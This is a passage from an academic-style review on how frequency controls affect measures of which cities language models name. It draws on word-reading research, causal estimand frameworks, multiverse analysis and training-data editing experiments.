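Abdallah and colleagues avoid removing popularity altogether, because the famous answer is sometimes right and a fixed penalty would then do harm. They designed b to be large when a model confidently picks a very popular option and small when popularity seems to agree with the truth. In the version with less popular wrong options, the correction raised accuracy by only 2.5 points.

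With the most popular wrong options, accuracy rose by 32 points after the correction, more than removing a bias can easily explain. Before the correction, these options had not lowered accuracy compared with random ones. Removing their pull should therefore have changed little, unless it had been greatly lowering accuracy and some advantage of nearly the same size had offset the loss. But in this version the right answer is always the least popular option, so a model could score 100% without any knowledge by always picking that option. Much of the gain probably comes from the correction pushing models towards the least popular option.

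A researcher can notice this kind of overcorrection only because the questions have right answers, which a prompt like "Name ten cities" does not. With a strong enough prior, dividing out popularity would put Dhaka above Paris, and the researcher could not tell from the new list whether the correction had removed a bias or added one.

### Raters who reward familiar text

Human raters could also turn exposure into something closer to a preference, because their judgments guide a model's later training. They commonly compare pairs of answers, and if they like what is familiar, training will reward familiar answers.

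In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) report that raters in datasets of human comparisons systematically tend to favour familiar text. They call this "typicality bias" and trace it to established findings in cognitive psychology. They argue that it plays a central role in mode collapse, in which a model's answers narrow to a few standard ones.

A short calculation shows how this could affect a list of cities. A common kind of training raises the raters' reward while penalising the model for moving away from its original behaviour. In the ideal case, the new probability of an answer is proportional to

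p × exp(r / β)

where p is the original probability, r is the reward, and β sets how strongly the penalty holds the model back. Suppose that two answers are equally good, and that raters only add a bonus for familiarity, equal to α × log p. The new probability is then proportional to p raised to the power 1 + α/β.

If α equals β, that power is 2. A pretrained model that opens its lists with Paris 30% of the time and with Dhaka 3% of the time has a ratio of 10 to 1. After this training the ratio is 100 to 1 because the raters preferred familiar answers, even though none of them compared the two cities. Testing whether the model would also favour Paris over Dhaka as the site for a new hospital requires a design that separates naming from valuing.

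This makes a frequency control harder to interpret. On a logarithmic scale, the bonus steepens the relation between corpus frequency and a city's probability by a factor of 1 + α/β. A regression on the count would fit this steeper line and subtract the raters' contribution along with the effect of pretraining. That suits a researcher who wants to remove every effect of familiarity, but one who wants to know what human feedback added would do better to compare the same model before and after that stage.

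Other work also traces much of the narrowing to later training, but not always to the raters' taste. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a study by Liu in which training on example answers preserved the variety of a model's output, while training on comparisons reduced it. Afterwards, for 40 to 79% of the questions in a standard test set, the model's answers all meant the same thing. This fits Zhang and colleagues' account, though it doesn't show that the raters' liking for the familiar reduced the variety.

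Sometimes the cause is much simpler. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* also describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced a cliché of machine-written fiction, the pairing of the name Elias with a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in the later training data of one open model. Like the page that the faulty scraper copied, these stories can make a name salient without anyone preferring it. A researcher who counts names only in the main training corpus would miss them and see what looks like an unexplained fondness for Elias.

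A rival account doesn't depend on raters preferring the familiar. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) argues that training a model to follow instructions damages its ability to give varied answers from one run to the next. The model can still describe a varied distribution, but its own answers vary far less. On this account, a city could come first in all twenty lists even if the model described it as only slightly more likely than the next city.

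Zhang and colleagues propose prompting a model to state a set of answers with their probabilities instead of giving a single answer. If Paris has a much smaller lead in these stated probabilities than in repeated lists, part of its salience probably comes from the narrowing. The stated probabilities would still not measure preference, since a model may also have learned them from how often each city appears in its training text.

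## How research on word reading handled the same problem

People read common words faster than rare ones, so reading researchers routinely control for frequency. This control risked removing the effect they were studying in two disputes, one about the age at which people learn a word and the other about how predictable a word is in its sentence.

### Words learned early

Adults read words and name pictures faster if they learned the words early in life. Psychologists call this the age-of-acquisition effect. Words learned early also tend to be common, so in 1995 Morrison and Ellis compared early and late words matched on frequency. Adults were still faster with the early words, and several later studies found the same.

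Zevin and Seidenberg (2002), in *Age of Acquisition Effects in Word Reading and Other Tasks*, argued that the matching had failed. Morrison and Ellis had used counts from a corpus of only about a million words, in which their early words averaged 23 occurrences and their late words 24. In the *Educator's Word Frequency Guide*, a much larger count that includes children's books, the averages were 477 and 107. Zevin and Seidenberg checked five sets of words, and in four of them the early and late words differed reliably on at least one measure of frequency or familiarity. The fifth set showed no reliable difference on any measure, and it had produced no age-of-acquisition effect.

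They also reanalysed response times to 528 words from three large datasets. After they controlled for the *Guide*'s frequencies and for properties such as length and familiarity, the age at which people thought they had learned a word explained at most 0.34% of the variance, which was not significant. Frequency explained between 0.7% and 2.9%.

This result is open to the over-control objection. Ratings of age of acquisition correlated at −0.68 with frequency in first-grade texts, but only at −0.17 with frequency in college texts. When Zevin and Seidenberg left out the texts for younger readers, age of acquisition explained more of the variance, and in one dataset it became significant. They acknowledged that the childhood counts could therefore be said to "covertly encode" age of acquisition, in which case controlling for them also removes the effect. They preferred the opposite interpretation,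 that people read early words faster because they have met them more often over their lives, but the regressions fit both interpretations.

### Separating timing from total exposure

Zevin and Seidenberg introduced a variable called frequency trajectory, which describes whether people meet a word mostly in childhood or mostly in adulthood. Two words can have the same total frequency but opposite trajectories. If early learning helps in itself, the word met mostly in childhood should still have an advantage. Trajectory also avoids the circularity of using the age at which children can name a picture, which is already a measure of performance. Words that are hard for children may be slow for adults for the same reasons.

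Zevin and Seidenberg tested this on a neural network that learned to convert the spellings of 2,891 short English words into sounds. They controlled the timing of 108 words, so that half appeared often at the start of training and rarely at the end, and the other half did the reverse. Words in the two halves were presented an average of 198 and 196 times in total. The words swapped roles between runs, so their other properties could not explain a difference. The early words had an advantage at first, but it had disappeared by the end of training. Training on "mist" and "foist" gives a network most of what it needs to pronounce "moist". In another simulation, early and late words had little spelling or sound in common, and the early advantage lasted. Zevin and Seidenberg concluded that early learning may matter for tasks like naming objects, where knowing one name hardly helps with learning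 another.

Bonin, Barry and colleagues (2004), in *The influence of age of acquisition in word reading and other tasks*, tested this idea in French. They took one frequency count from primary-school books and one from adult texts, and standardised both. The sum of the two served as total frequency, and the adult count minus the child count served as trajectory. The child and adult counts correlated at 0.68, but the sum and the difference of two standardised variables are always uncorrelated:

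Cov(adult + child, adult − child) = Var(adult) − Var(child) = 1 − 1 = 0

Thirty-six students read 200 words aloud, and Bonin and colleagues analysed the times for 190 of them. For four other tasks, they reanalysed their own earlier experiments. These are the standardised coefficients from regressions that leave out age of acquisition. A negative figure for total frequency means that people respond faster to common words, and a positive figure for trajectory means that they respond more slowly to words met mostly in adulthood:

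| Task | Total frequency | Trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| Reading words aloud | −0.19 | Not significant |
| Spelling words from dictation | −0.32 | Not significant |
| Naming pictures aloud | −0.18 | 0.21 |
| Writing the names of pictures | −0.18 | 0.23 |
| Deciding whether letters form a word | −0.36 | 0.14 |

The pattern largely fits the prediction. Trajectory affected picture naming, where the link between a thing and its name is arbitrary, but not the conversion of spelling into sound or the reverse. Leftover effects of total frequency can't easily explain this, because total frequency affected reading aloud about as much as picture naming.

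Also controlling for age of acquisition made the results harder to interpret. When Bonin and colleagues included the age at which children could name each picture, trajectory no longer had a significant effect on picture naming. But trajectory influences when children learn a word, so age of acquisition is partly a mediator, and controlling for it can hide a real effect of trajectory.

### What remained unsettled

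Trajectory did not end the dispute about reading aloud. With total frequency and trajectory controlled, the age at which children could name a picture still predicted how fast adults read the word in the French data. Bonin and colleagues suggest that this may be an artefact of using one kind of performance to predict another, but they don't rule out a real effect of words that children learn before they can read. They also criticise Zevin and Seidenberg for ignoring the words' initial sounds, which accounted for about 45% of the variance in the French reading times. They estimate that controlling for initial sounds would have made rated age of acquisition a significant predictor in one of the two English datasets on reading aloud.

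The result for deciding whether letters form a word did not hold up well. In *Does frequency trajectory influence word identification?* (2013), Lété and Bonin compared words that became less frequent between first-grade books and books for grades three to five (from 203 to 61 per million) with words that became more frequent (from 28 to 199). This trajectory strongly affected when people thought they had learned the words, but it had no reliable effect on any of the word recognition tasks. Total frequency strongly affected all of them.

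Brysbaert and Ghyselinck, in *The Effect of Age-of-Acquisition*, doubt that total exposure can explain the age-of-acquisition effect in word tasks. If people learn early words at about 5 and late words at about 10, a 20-year-old has known them for 15 and 10 years, a ratio of 1.5 to 1. Common and rare words can easily differ in frequency by 20 to 1. If only the number of encounters mattered, age of acquisition should have a much smaller effect than frequency, but in word tasks the two effects are about equal. The age-of-acquisition effect should also shrink as people get older, but it does not. The first part of this argument assumes that people meet early and late words equally often once they know them. Zevin and Seidenberg argued that the matching had not ensured this, since the *Guide*'s counts for Morrison and Ellis's words differed by more than four to one.

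Simulations haven't settled the matter either. Zevin and Seidenberg trained their network on all the words from the start, though some appeared only rarely. Monaghan and Ellis (2010) instead added words gradually during training and did find age-of-acquisition effects in reading. They attribute these effects to the network becoming less able to change as it learns.

Both sides also face a more general problem with the usual methods in this field, analysis of variance and multiple regression. These methods assume that the experimenter has set the values of age of acquisition and frequency, but researchers estimate those values from ratings and corpora. Lewis (2006), in *Chasing psycholinguistic effects*, used a simulation to show that this mismatch can produce an effect where none exists, much as a noisy corpus count can leave a false effect of prominence. Trajectory has the same problem because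 it is a difference between two estimated counts. Lewis recommends structural equation modelling, which can treat a measured score as an imperfect indicator of the underlying quantity.

### Surprisal and rarity

Surprisal measures how improbable a word is in its context. If a language model gives a word probability p after the preceding words, the word's surprisal is −log p. People take longer to read words with high surprisal, which many researchers see as evidence that readers predict what comes next. But rare words also tend to have high surprisal, so part of the effect may come from frequency.

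Momen and Zarrieß (2026), in *The Frequency Confound in Language-Model Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty*, examined this overlap in 15,155 words used as metaphors, which people had rated for novelty. They computed surprisal with eight Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and with 154 checkpoints (copies saved during training) of the smallest model. They also counted how often each word had occurred in Pythia's public training text up to each checkpoint.

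Novelty had a rank correlation of 0.63 with a word's rarity in the training text and 0.66 with its rarity in general English. Surprisal from the fully trained smallest model reached only 0.45, and larger models did worse. Surprisal came closest to matching rarity's correlation with novelty after 128 training steps, when it reached 0.62. It was then almost the same measure as rarity in the training text, with which it correlated at 0.95. By the end of training, its correlation with rarity had fallen to about 0.60. The end-of-training figures imply a partial correlation of roughly 0.1 between surprisal and novelty with frequency held constant. This doesn't prove that context hardly matters for novelty, since the raters may have reacted partly to unusual words rather than to unusual metaphors.

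*On the Role of Context in Reading Time Prediction* (Opedal, Chodroff and colleagues, 2024) removed frequency from surprisal directly. The study used eye-tracking data from 11 languages and surprisal from mGPT, a multilingual model. The residual surprisal explained much less of the variance in reading times than ordinary surprisal did. Opedal and colleagues concluded that earlier work may have overstated the role of context.

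The full regression explained exactly as much as before, so the procedure only changed how much was attributed to each variable. Opedal and colleagues state that they assign the part shared by frequency and surprisal to frequency. When they assigned it to surprisal instead, frequency still explained more in most languages. That result makes their ranking of the two variables more convincing, but it doesn't show how much of the shared part belongs to context.

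Their algebra shows why reading times alone cannot decide this. Let F be a word's rarity, S its surprisal, and A = F − S its association with the context, meaning how much more likely the context makes it. A regression on rarity and surprisal can then be rewritten as one on rarity and association:

a + bF + cS = a + (b + c)F − cA

If b is 2 and c is 3, the coefficient of rarity is 2 in one version and 5 in the other, but both versions predict the same reading time for every word.

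In a follow-up, *Revisiting the Estimation of Unigram Surprisal in Computational Psycholinguistics*, Hopton, Re and colleagues (2026) object that this paper took surprisal from mGPT but frequencies from a separate database. The two papers share three authors. The follow-up estimated frequency from mGPT itself, by having it generate text and averaging the probabilities it gave to each word along the way. The choice of estimate can matter a lot. After "The soup was seasoned with", the database frequencies give "salt" and "coriander" nearly the same association with the context, 11.7 and 11.5, while the model's own frequencies give 16.7 and 22.9. The new estimates also have problems, because mGPT generated text mostly in a few languages, such as Hebrew and Greek. Association predicted reading times better with the new frequencies, but frequency remained a stronger predictor than surprisal.

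Hopton and colleagues also distinguish between using a frequency estimate to describe the text people have produced and using it to represent a reader's expectations. The most accurate estimate of one may be a poor estimate of the other. In the metaphor study, rarity in general English was slightly closer to people's ratings, while rarity in Pythia's training text was slightly closer to the models' surprisal.

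Varying the context while keeping the words the same gives more direct evidence about context. *From Exposure to Expectation* (2026), a study of Spanish reading, reports that the standardised effect of surprisal on reading time, controlling for frequency and word length, was 0.073 when mGPT had the previous 20 words and 0.050 when it had only the previous three. A word's frequency doesn't depend on how much context the model gets, so the larger effect with 20 words is hard to attribute to frequency.

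### Applying this to cities

In both disputes, researchers learned more from a factor that varied while total frequency stayed the same than from adding another covariate. A researcher could copy the French design by counting each city's mentions separately in articles and in drop-down menus. After taking logarithms of both counts and standardising them, their sum would roughly measure total exposure, and their difference would indicate which kind of text the mentions come from. If a model names "article cities" earlier than "menu cities" with the same total, the amount of repetition alone cannot explain the order.

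But the comparison with word reading is limited, because reading aloud, unlike free recall, doesn't require people to come up with the words. Picture naming is closer to free recall, but each picture usually has one expected name, so the task has no real equivalent to choosing among cities for a list. The timing of exposure is also less useful for models than for people, because developers usually shuffle the text used in the main training stage, which spreads a city's mentions throughout it.

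The biggest difference is that the age-of-acquisition hypothesis is about when people meet a word, which can change without changing how often they meet it in total, whereas a city's prominence probably works partly by raising its total mentions. Any measure that is uncorrelated with total mentions leaves out that part of prominence's influence, so even a perfect equivalent of trajectory could not show how much salience a frequency control had removed.

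## Which causal question each analysis answers

Whether controlling for frequency improves an analysis depends on the estimand, the exact quantity the researcher wants to estimate. Lundberg, Johnson and Stewart (2021) propose in *What Is Your Estimand?* that researchers define the estimand before choosing a statistical method.

In their procedure, the researcher first defines the target quantity without referring to a regression. "The effect of prominence on salience" is too vague. A precise version would be the average change in Smith's S, over all cities with more than 100,000 people, if newspapers had covered each city twice as much in the ten years before the corpus ends. Nobody can observe that change, so the researcher next uses causal assumptions to link it to something observable, such as the difference in salience between equally rich cities with different amounts of coverage. Choosing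 an estimation method is the third step, so someone who starts by asking whether to add frequency to a regression has skipped the first two.

The definition also has to specify the outcome. *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025) compares several measures from category lists that people produced in Italian. The share of people who named an item, the share who named it first and an index of availability correlated with one another at 0.75 to 0.95. An item's mean position hardly correlated with any of them (−0.09 to −0.21), perhaps partly because mean position is mostly chance when only one or two people named the item. Still, a researcher who reports that prominence raises recall should say whether models name prominent cities more often or just earlier.

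### Effects before controls

The sociologist Okubo (2026), in *A Multiverse of Good and Bad Controls*, applies the same principle to multiverse analysis, in which researchers run every plausible version of a regression and report all the results. Ten optional controls give 2¹⁰, or 1,024, versions. Okubo objects that many of these versions don't estimate the same thing, because some leave out a confounder and others include a mediator. Researchers must therefore settle which effect they want to estimate and which variables cause which before they choose controls or average results across different sets of them.

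One of Okubo's examples is how much more people earn in jobs with a union contract. If workers first choose an occupation, and only some occupations are unionised, occupation is a confounder and the analysis must adjust for it. If getting a union job affects which occupation a worker ends up in, occupation is a mediator and adjusting for it removes part of the effect. In 1982 data on 595 American household heads, the pay advantage was about 10.8% after adjusting for occupation and industry, and 7.4% without adjusting for them.

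Both accounts could also be partly right, if occupation before the union job is a confounder and occupation afterwards is a mediator. Data from a single year include only the later occupation, so no choice of controls gives the right answer. Counting mentions of Paris in a corpus has much the same problem, because the total combines mentions that made the city famous with mentions that resulted from its fame.

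Running every version of an analysis can make a result look more fragile or more solid than it is. In the 1982 data, about a fifth of the 768 versions gave a negative effect, so the pay advantage looked fragile. But only 16 versions were valid under at least one of Okubo's causal diagrams, and all 16 gave a positive and statistically significant effect. In a simulation with a true effect of 0.5, the result looked solid because every estimate was positive and 99% were significant, but the average estimate ranged from 0.09 to 0.50 across four rival diagrams.

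Automatic selection of controls doesn't solve this. Okubo tried two selection methods on the simulated data, and both kept the mediator in every run because it predicted the outcome well. The resulting estimates were on average 0.42 too low. Such methods would also keep corpus frequency whenever frequency predicts recall, whatever its causal role.

### Six analyses of the same cities

A researcher studying which cities a model names could run at least six analyses, each with its own estimand:

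| Analysis | Question it answers | Assumption it needs | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lists without adjustment | Which cities will users see? | The prompts and settings resemble real use | Why the model names these cities |
| Lists adjusted for corpus frequency | Does anything beyond the count matter? | The count measures exposure well, and the curve has the right shape | The total effect of prominence, if attention raises the count |
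| Lists adjusted for an outside measure of prominence | Does the model depart from public attention? | The measure reflects the attention of the relevant public | What causes the departure |
| The same model before and after later training | What did later training change? | Both versions face a comparable task | Where the original order came from |
| "Name" and "which matter most" for the same cities | Does ease of recall match stated value? | The wordings differ only in what they ask for | Whether the stated value guides other choices |
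| Retraining on edited text | What does exposure cause? | The edit changes nothing else that matters | Why people wrote about the city |

### Unadjusted lists

The first analysis describes what users see, so it doesn't require a causal diagram. A user who asks for ten cities sees Paris whether the model lists it because it is famous or because it appears in many drop-down menus in the corpus. Controlling for frequency would make the description less accurate. The hard part is choosing prompts and settings that resemble real use.

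In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) gave 105 models 96 requests such as "Name a tree", up to eight times each, and asked for one-word replies. "Oak" made up 95% of the trees, and in 28 categories a single answer made up at least 80% of replies. Most of these top answers stayed the same when Parikh dropped the one-word limit, but the most common painter changed from Picasso to van Gogh. "Diamond" made up 30% of replies to "Name a gemstone", but 88% when Parikh asked 44 of the models for "a precious stone" instead. Parikh could switch off reasoning before an answer in 25 models, and 22 of them gave more conventional answers with it on.

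Unadjusted lists also don't show that a model can't produce the cities it omits. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) tests models on problems with several correct solutions. In one setting, the lowest-ranked solutions each made up only 4 to 10% of the models' free answers, but with a cue the models produced solutions at every rank at least 95% of the time on average. The paper adds that a cue supplies information, so success with one doesn't show that the model had considered that solution when answering freely.

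The same paper gives a reason to start a new conversation for every list. When an earlier answer stayed in the conversation, an OLMo model repeated it more often. The increase was 15 percentage points if the answer was already the model's default and 33 points if it was an alternative. Cued success for the other solutions changed by less than one point.

### Frequency-adjusted lists

Parikh also tested whether models give the most common word in each category, using word frequencies from a mix of corpora. Frequency had some influence, with an average rank correlation of 0.30 within categories between a word's frequency and the number of times models gave it as an answer. But the most popular answer was the most frequent word in only 14 of 96 categories. For example, "potato" is more common than "carrot" but made up 4 of 828 answers about vegetables. If models had picked among their own answers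 in proportion to word frequency, the most popular answer would have averaged 12% of answers instead of 63%.

These results are good evidence that something beyond total word frequency affects what models name, but they don't show that it is importance. The gap between 12% and 63% would arise even if frequency determined every favourite, as long as later training narrowed the answers. The 14 categories are a better test, but they depend on the counts. Parikh argues that counting a word's other meanings favours the frequency explanation. Counting them can also weaken that explanation, since "plane" is the name of a tree but its high count comes mostly from aircraft.

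Counts are even less reliable for names of several words. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) tests whether models learn concepts in order of how often their names occur. It averages the log counts of each word and each pair of neighbouring words in a name, and acknowledges that this confuses how common the words are in English with exposure to the concept. For Salt Lake City, such an average would include every occurrence of "salt", "lake" and "city". However, the paper fixed its estimator and decision rule before querying any model, which prevents researchers from choosing whichever count gives more interesting residuals.

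### Public attention as the standard

An auditor may care more about whether a model's lists of cities match what people pay attention to than about why the model names a particular city. The auditor would adjust for an outside measure of prominence, such as page views or the share of people who have heard of each city, and not for corpus frequency.

If a faulty scraper copied a small town's page a thousand times, a frequency control would treat the town as unremarkable, because the model recalls it about as often as its count predicts. Adjusting for public recognition would make the town stand out, which is what the auditor wants, since the model names a town that hardly anyone has heard of. However, this analysis wouldn't identify the copied page as the cause, because a bad survey or a quirk of later training could produce a similar result.

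Comparing models' answers with people's lists is a version of this analysis. Parikh used published norms that record which member of a category people named first, and found that the models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of 20 categories. On average, the most common answer made up 69% of model answers and 36% of people's first answers. Oak made up 95% of the models' answers for trees, but only 31% of people named it first. Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of people but appeared in only 3 of 828 model answers.

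Countries were the main exception. Two thirds of the people named their own country, the United States, which the models named only twice in 820 answers. Exposure is a hard way to explain this result, because English text surely mentions the United States very often. The models' answers are also hard to call a mistake, because a model has no home country. People asked for cities may also start with their own. These norms come from American undergraduates around 2004, so a fair comparison would need respondents from many places.

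### Before and after later training

A pretrained (base) model and the finished model built from it share the same pretraining counts. Those counts therefore do not confound a comparison of the two, so the comparison needs no frequency control. Later training may still strengthen the effect of the counts, for example if raters reward familiar answers.

Parikh compared successive versions of several open models. For OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of answers that matched the most common answer among the 105 models rose from 23% in the base model to 54% after training on example answers, then to 57% after two further stages. Most of the change came earlier than in Liu's study, though Parikh measured agreement with other models and Liu measured variety within one model.

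Part of the jump from 23% to 54% came from the model learning to answer questions, because a base model only continues a text. Parikh therefore also compared the probabilities that each version gave to about six common answers per category. The base model already ranked the panel's favourite first in 68% of categories, against 17% by chance. Training on examples left that figure unchanged but raised the favourite's share of the probability from 44% to 58%. For most categories, then, later training seems to have strengthened a ranking that pretraining had already produced.

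Some answers appear only in later stages of training. When asked to pick any word, the base model never said "serendipity" in 199 attempts. After training on examples, it said "serendipity" 14% of the time, although the word appeared in only 395 of the 2.15 million examples. After the last stage, it said the word 2% of the time. Comparing stages can show when such a change happened, but not why.

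### Naming and valuing

To separate ease of recall from stated value, the researcher keeps the cities fixed and changes the question. In one condition, the researcher asks the model to name any cities. In the other, the researcher shows it pairs from a fixed set, which includes cities it rarely names, and asks which city in each pair matters more. If the set included only cities the model had listed, recall would already have determined which cities could be chosen.

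Blumer and colleagues show that the second condition needs extensive checking. They put each of 200 baby names into two pairs, presented every pair in both orders, and asked the question in 50 wordings, for 20,000 answers per model. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose whichever name came first 82% of the time. The results for every feature they examined in detail varied across wordings by more than chance could explain.

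How common a name is in the American population hardly affected the models' choices. They chose the more common name 45 to 52% of the time, depending on the model. They chose the name given to more babies in 2020 between 65 and 75% of the time, but the name more popular in 1960 only 34 to 42% of the time. Their choices followed recent fashion rather than overall frequency. But all the names came from the 100 most common for each sex, which leaves little range for frequency to show an effect, and census counts are only loosely related to how often a name occurs in text. A set of cities ranging from Paris to small towns would be a stronger test of frequency.

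If Paris leads the free lists but Dhaka wins most pairs, the model's salience ranking is a poor guide to its stated values. If Paris leads in both, the result is less informative, because writers often call Paris one of the world's great cities and a model could repeat that judgment when asked "which matters more". PopMCQ also gave some evidence that models are more likely to choose famous options on purely factual questions. Asking about a decision, such as where to build a hospital, comes closer to measuring preference than asking which city matters, but the answer applies only to that decision.

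### Editing the training text

None of the five analyses above changes what a model has read. Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, developed a method that does. They used OLMo 2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, whose developers had published the training text and many intermediate versions. The method has three stages:

- Choose test questions that the model began to answer correctly at a certain point in training.
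- Find documents that might be responsible in the text the model read just before that point.
- Replace those documents, train again from the previous saved version, and compare the result with the original.

In the main experiment, models answered questions about simple facts, such as which country a place is in. A model passed if it gave the right answer a higher probability than the other candidates. Nadkarni and colleagues first replaced documents that mentioned both terms of a fact, such as Paris and France. This changed 0.5 to 4.7% of the documents. Accuracy fell, but stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above a baseline that always gives the most common answer for that kind of fact. They then replaced every document that mentioned either term, which was 17 to 44% of the text, and the models did no better than the baseline.

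They also ran the experiment in reverse, by moving documents with both terms forward from the next portion of text. The models then learned more of those facts early, though not all of them. Accuracy on other facts hardly changed in both experiments, which suggests the edits did not simply make the models better or worse overall. Each result is an average of five runs, because identical training gave slightly different models each time.

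The experiments show that mentions cause models to learn facts, and that mentions of the two terms together are only part of the cause. The remaining accuracy might come from earlier text or from chains of documents that link the terms indirectly. The study doesn't measure free recall, and a model that can pick France as the country of Paris might still rarely name Paris in a list. The experiments also covered only short stretches early in training.

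A version for cities could test the frequency control's assumption that every mention has the same effect. The researcher would remove 10,000 mentions of a city from drop-down menus in one training run and 10,000 from news articles in another, then ask both models for lists of cities. If removing the menu mentions changed the lists more, two cities with equal counts could still have had different amounts of the exposure that affects the lists.

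Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025), in *How New Data Permeates LLM Knowledge and How to Dilute It*, give a reason to doubt that mentions are equal. They wrote 1,320 short texts with Gemini 1.5 Pro, each built around one of twelve keywords, including Guatemala, Tajikistan and Canada. They added one text at a time to the further training of PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. Then they measured how much the keyword's probability had risen in unrelated sentences on the same theme:

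priming score = average of (probability after training / probability before)

One text claimed that people associate joy with vermilion. Afterwards, a model also suggested vermilion as the colour of polluted water. The effect was much weaker for sentences on other themes.

The best predictor of this spillover was how unexpected the keyword had been in the inserted text. The keyword spread to other sentences mainly when the model had given it a probability below about one in a thousand. The pattern was already visible after three presentations of a text, with 19 other batches of training between them. Sun and colleagues also rewrote the 48 texts with the strongest effects so that intermediate steps made the keyword less surprising. This cut the priming score by a median of 75% in PaLM 2 and about 50% in the other models, while the models still learned the text. This result makes it more likely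 that surprise is a cause of the spillover, although the mechanism remains unknown.

A mention in an unexpected place may raise a city's recall more than another line in a list of capitals, but a corpus count weights both equally. The size of this effect in ordinary pretraining is uncertain because each inserted text filled one of eight places in a batch, usually for 20 to 40 batches in a row, which is a far larger share of training than a single page normally gets. The study also measured how the model predicted the next word in a sentence, not which cities it listed.

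Retraining still doesn't show whether frequency is a mediator or a confounder. That requires evidence from outside the model, such as whether interest in a city rises before or after the number of articles about it.

### Reporting both estimates

Researchers often can't settle that dispute, so Wysocki and colleagues advise them to report results with and without the control. Parikh tests raw open-ended answers against word frequency but gives no frequency-adjusted score. Blumer and colleagues report both a raw win rate for each feature and a regression coefficient that accounts for other features, but they study choices between pairs, not lists. Neither study ranks freely named items both with and without a frequency control, though another study may.

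*Consistency Without Alignment* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for human word associations, examining which concepts serve as cue words in a large association database. Corpus frequency predicted this strongly, with a coefficient of 2.95, but the coefficient fell to 0.47 once the analysis included how often people gave each word as a response. The paper concludes that response frequency subsumes corpus frequency. But interpreting the drop also requires knowing how the cue list was built. The database's makers had added words to it because people often gave them as responses. If common words come to mind more easily, response frequency is a mediator here, and the coefficient fell because corpus frequency acted through response frequency, not because it had no effect.

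A researcher can have good reason to report estimates both with and without adjustment for frequency, but calling both "salience" leaves the reader to choose between them. If frequency is a mediator, the unadjusted figure estimates the total effect and the adjusted one, under further assumptions, estimates the direct effect, so both can be correct. If the researcher wants only the total effect but doubts the causal diagram, both figures are estimates of that same effect, and at most one is correct unless they happen to agree.

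The two figures can also serve as limits when both diagrams are partly right. Suppose that early mentions made a city prominent and its prominence then produced later mentions. In a simple linear model:

total effect = adjusted slope + s × (unadjusted slope − adjusted slope)

Here s is the share of the link between prominence and frequency that exists because attention led people to write. With the invented slopes of 0.17 and 0.60, the total effect is 0.17 if s is 0, 0.39 if s is 0.5, and 0.60 if s is 1.

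This only works if the count has no error, all mentions affect recall equally, and nothing else, such as a country's wealth, influences both prominence and recall. If any of these conditions fails, the true effect can lie outside the range. For example, if frequency is purely a confounder and the count is noisy, the true effect of prominence may be zero, which is below both figures. The adjusted figure can also be the higher one, as in the union example, where adjustment raised the estimate because union contracts were more common in lower-paid occupations.

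Okubo's remedy is to publish the diagrams along with the numbers. For every disputed arrow, the researcher cites evidence or explains why the arrow is plausible, and includes the diagram under which the finding would fail. The paper then reports the estimates that each diagram allows, and names any diagram for which the data allow none. Okubo also splits the spread of results into two parts:

structural share = variance between diagrams / (variance between diagrams + variance within them)

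For cities, the variance within a diagram would come from choices such as the shape of the frequency curve. A high share would mean that the causal dispute matters more than these choices. But the share is automatically 100% if each diagram has only one regression and the results differ. Its median was also 49% in a simulation without real disagreement. Okubo therefore recommends reading it alongside the gap between the estimates and the uncertainty of that gap.

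Even a full set of diagrams may not include the correct one. When Okubo added an unmeasured confounder to a simulation, the estimate under the otherwise correct diagram was 0.20 too high, and the spread of results did not reveal the error.

Reporting both estimates is most useful when the researcher can also narrow the range of s. Dated documents might show that 40 to 80% of the link between a city's prominence and its count comes from attention that preceded the mentions. If the other assumptions held, the total effect in the example would lie between 0.34 and 0.51, instead of between 0.17 and 0.60.
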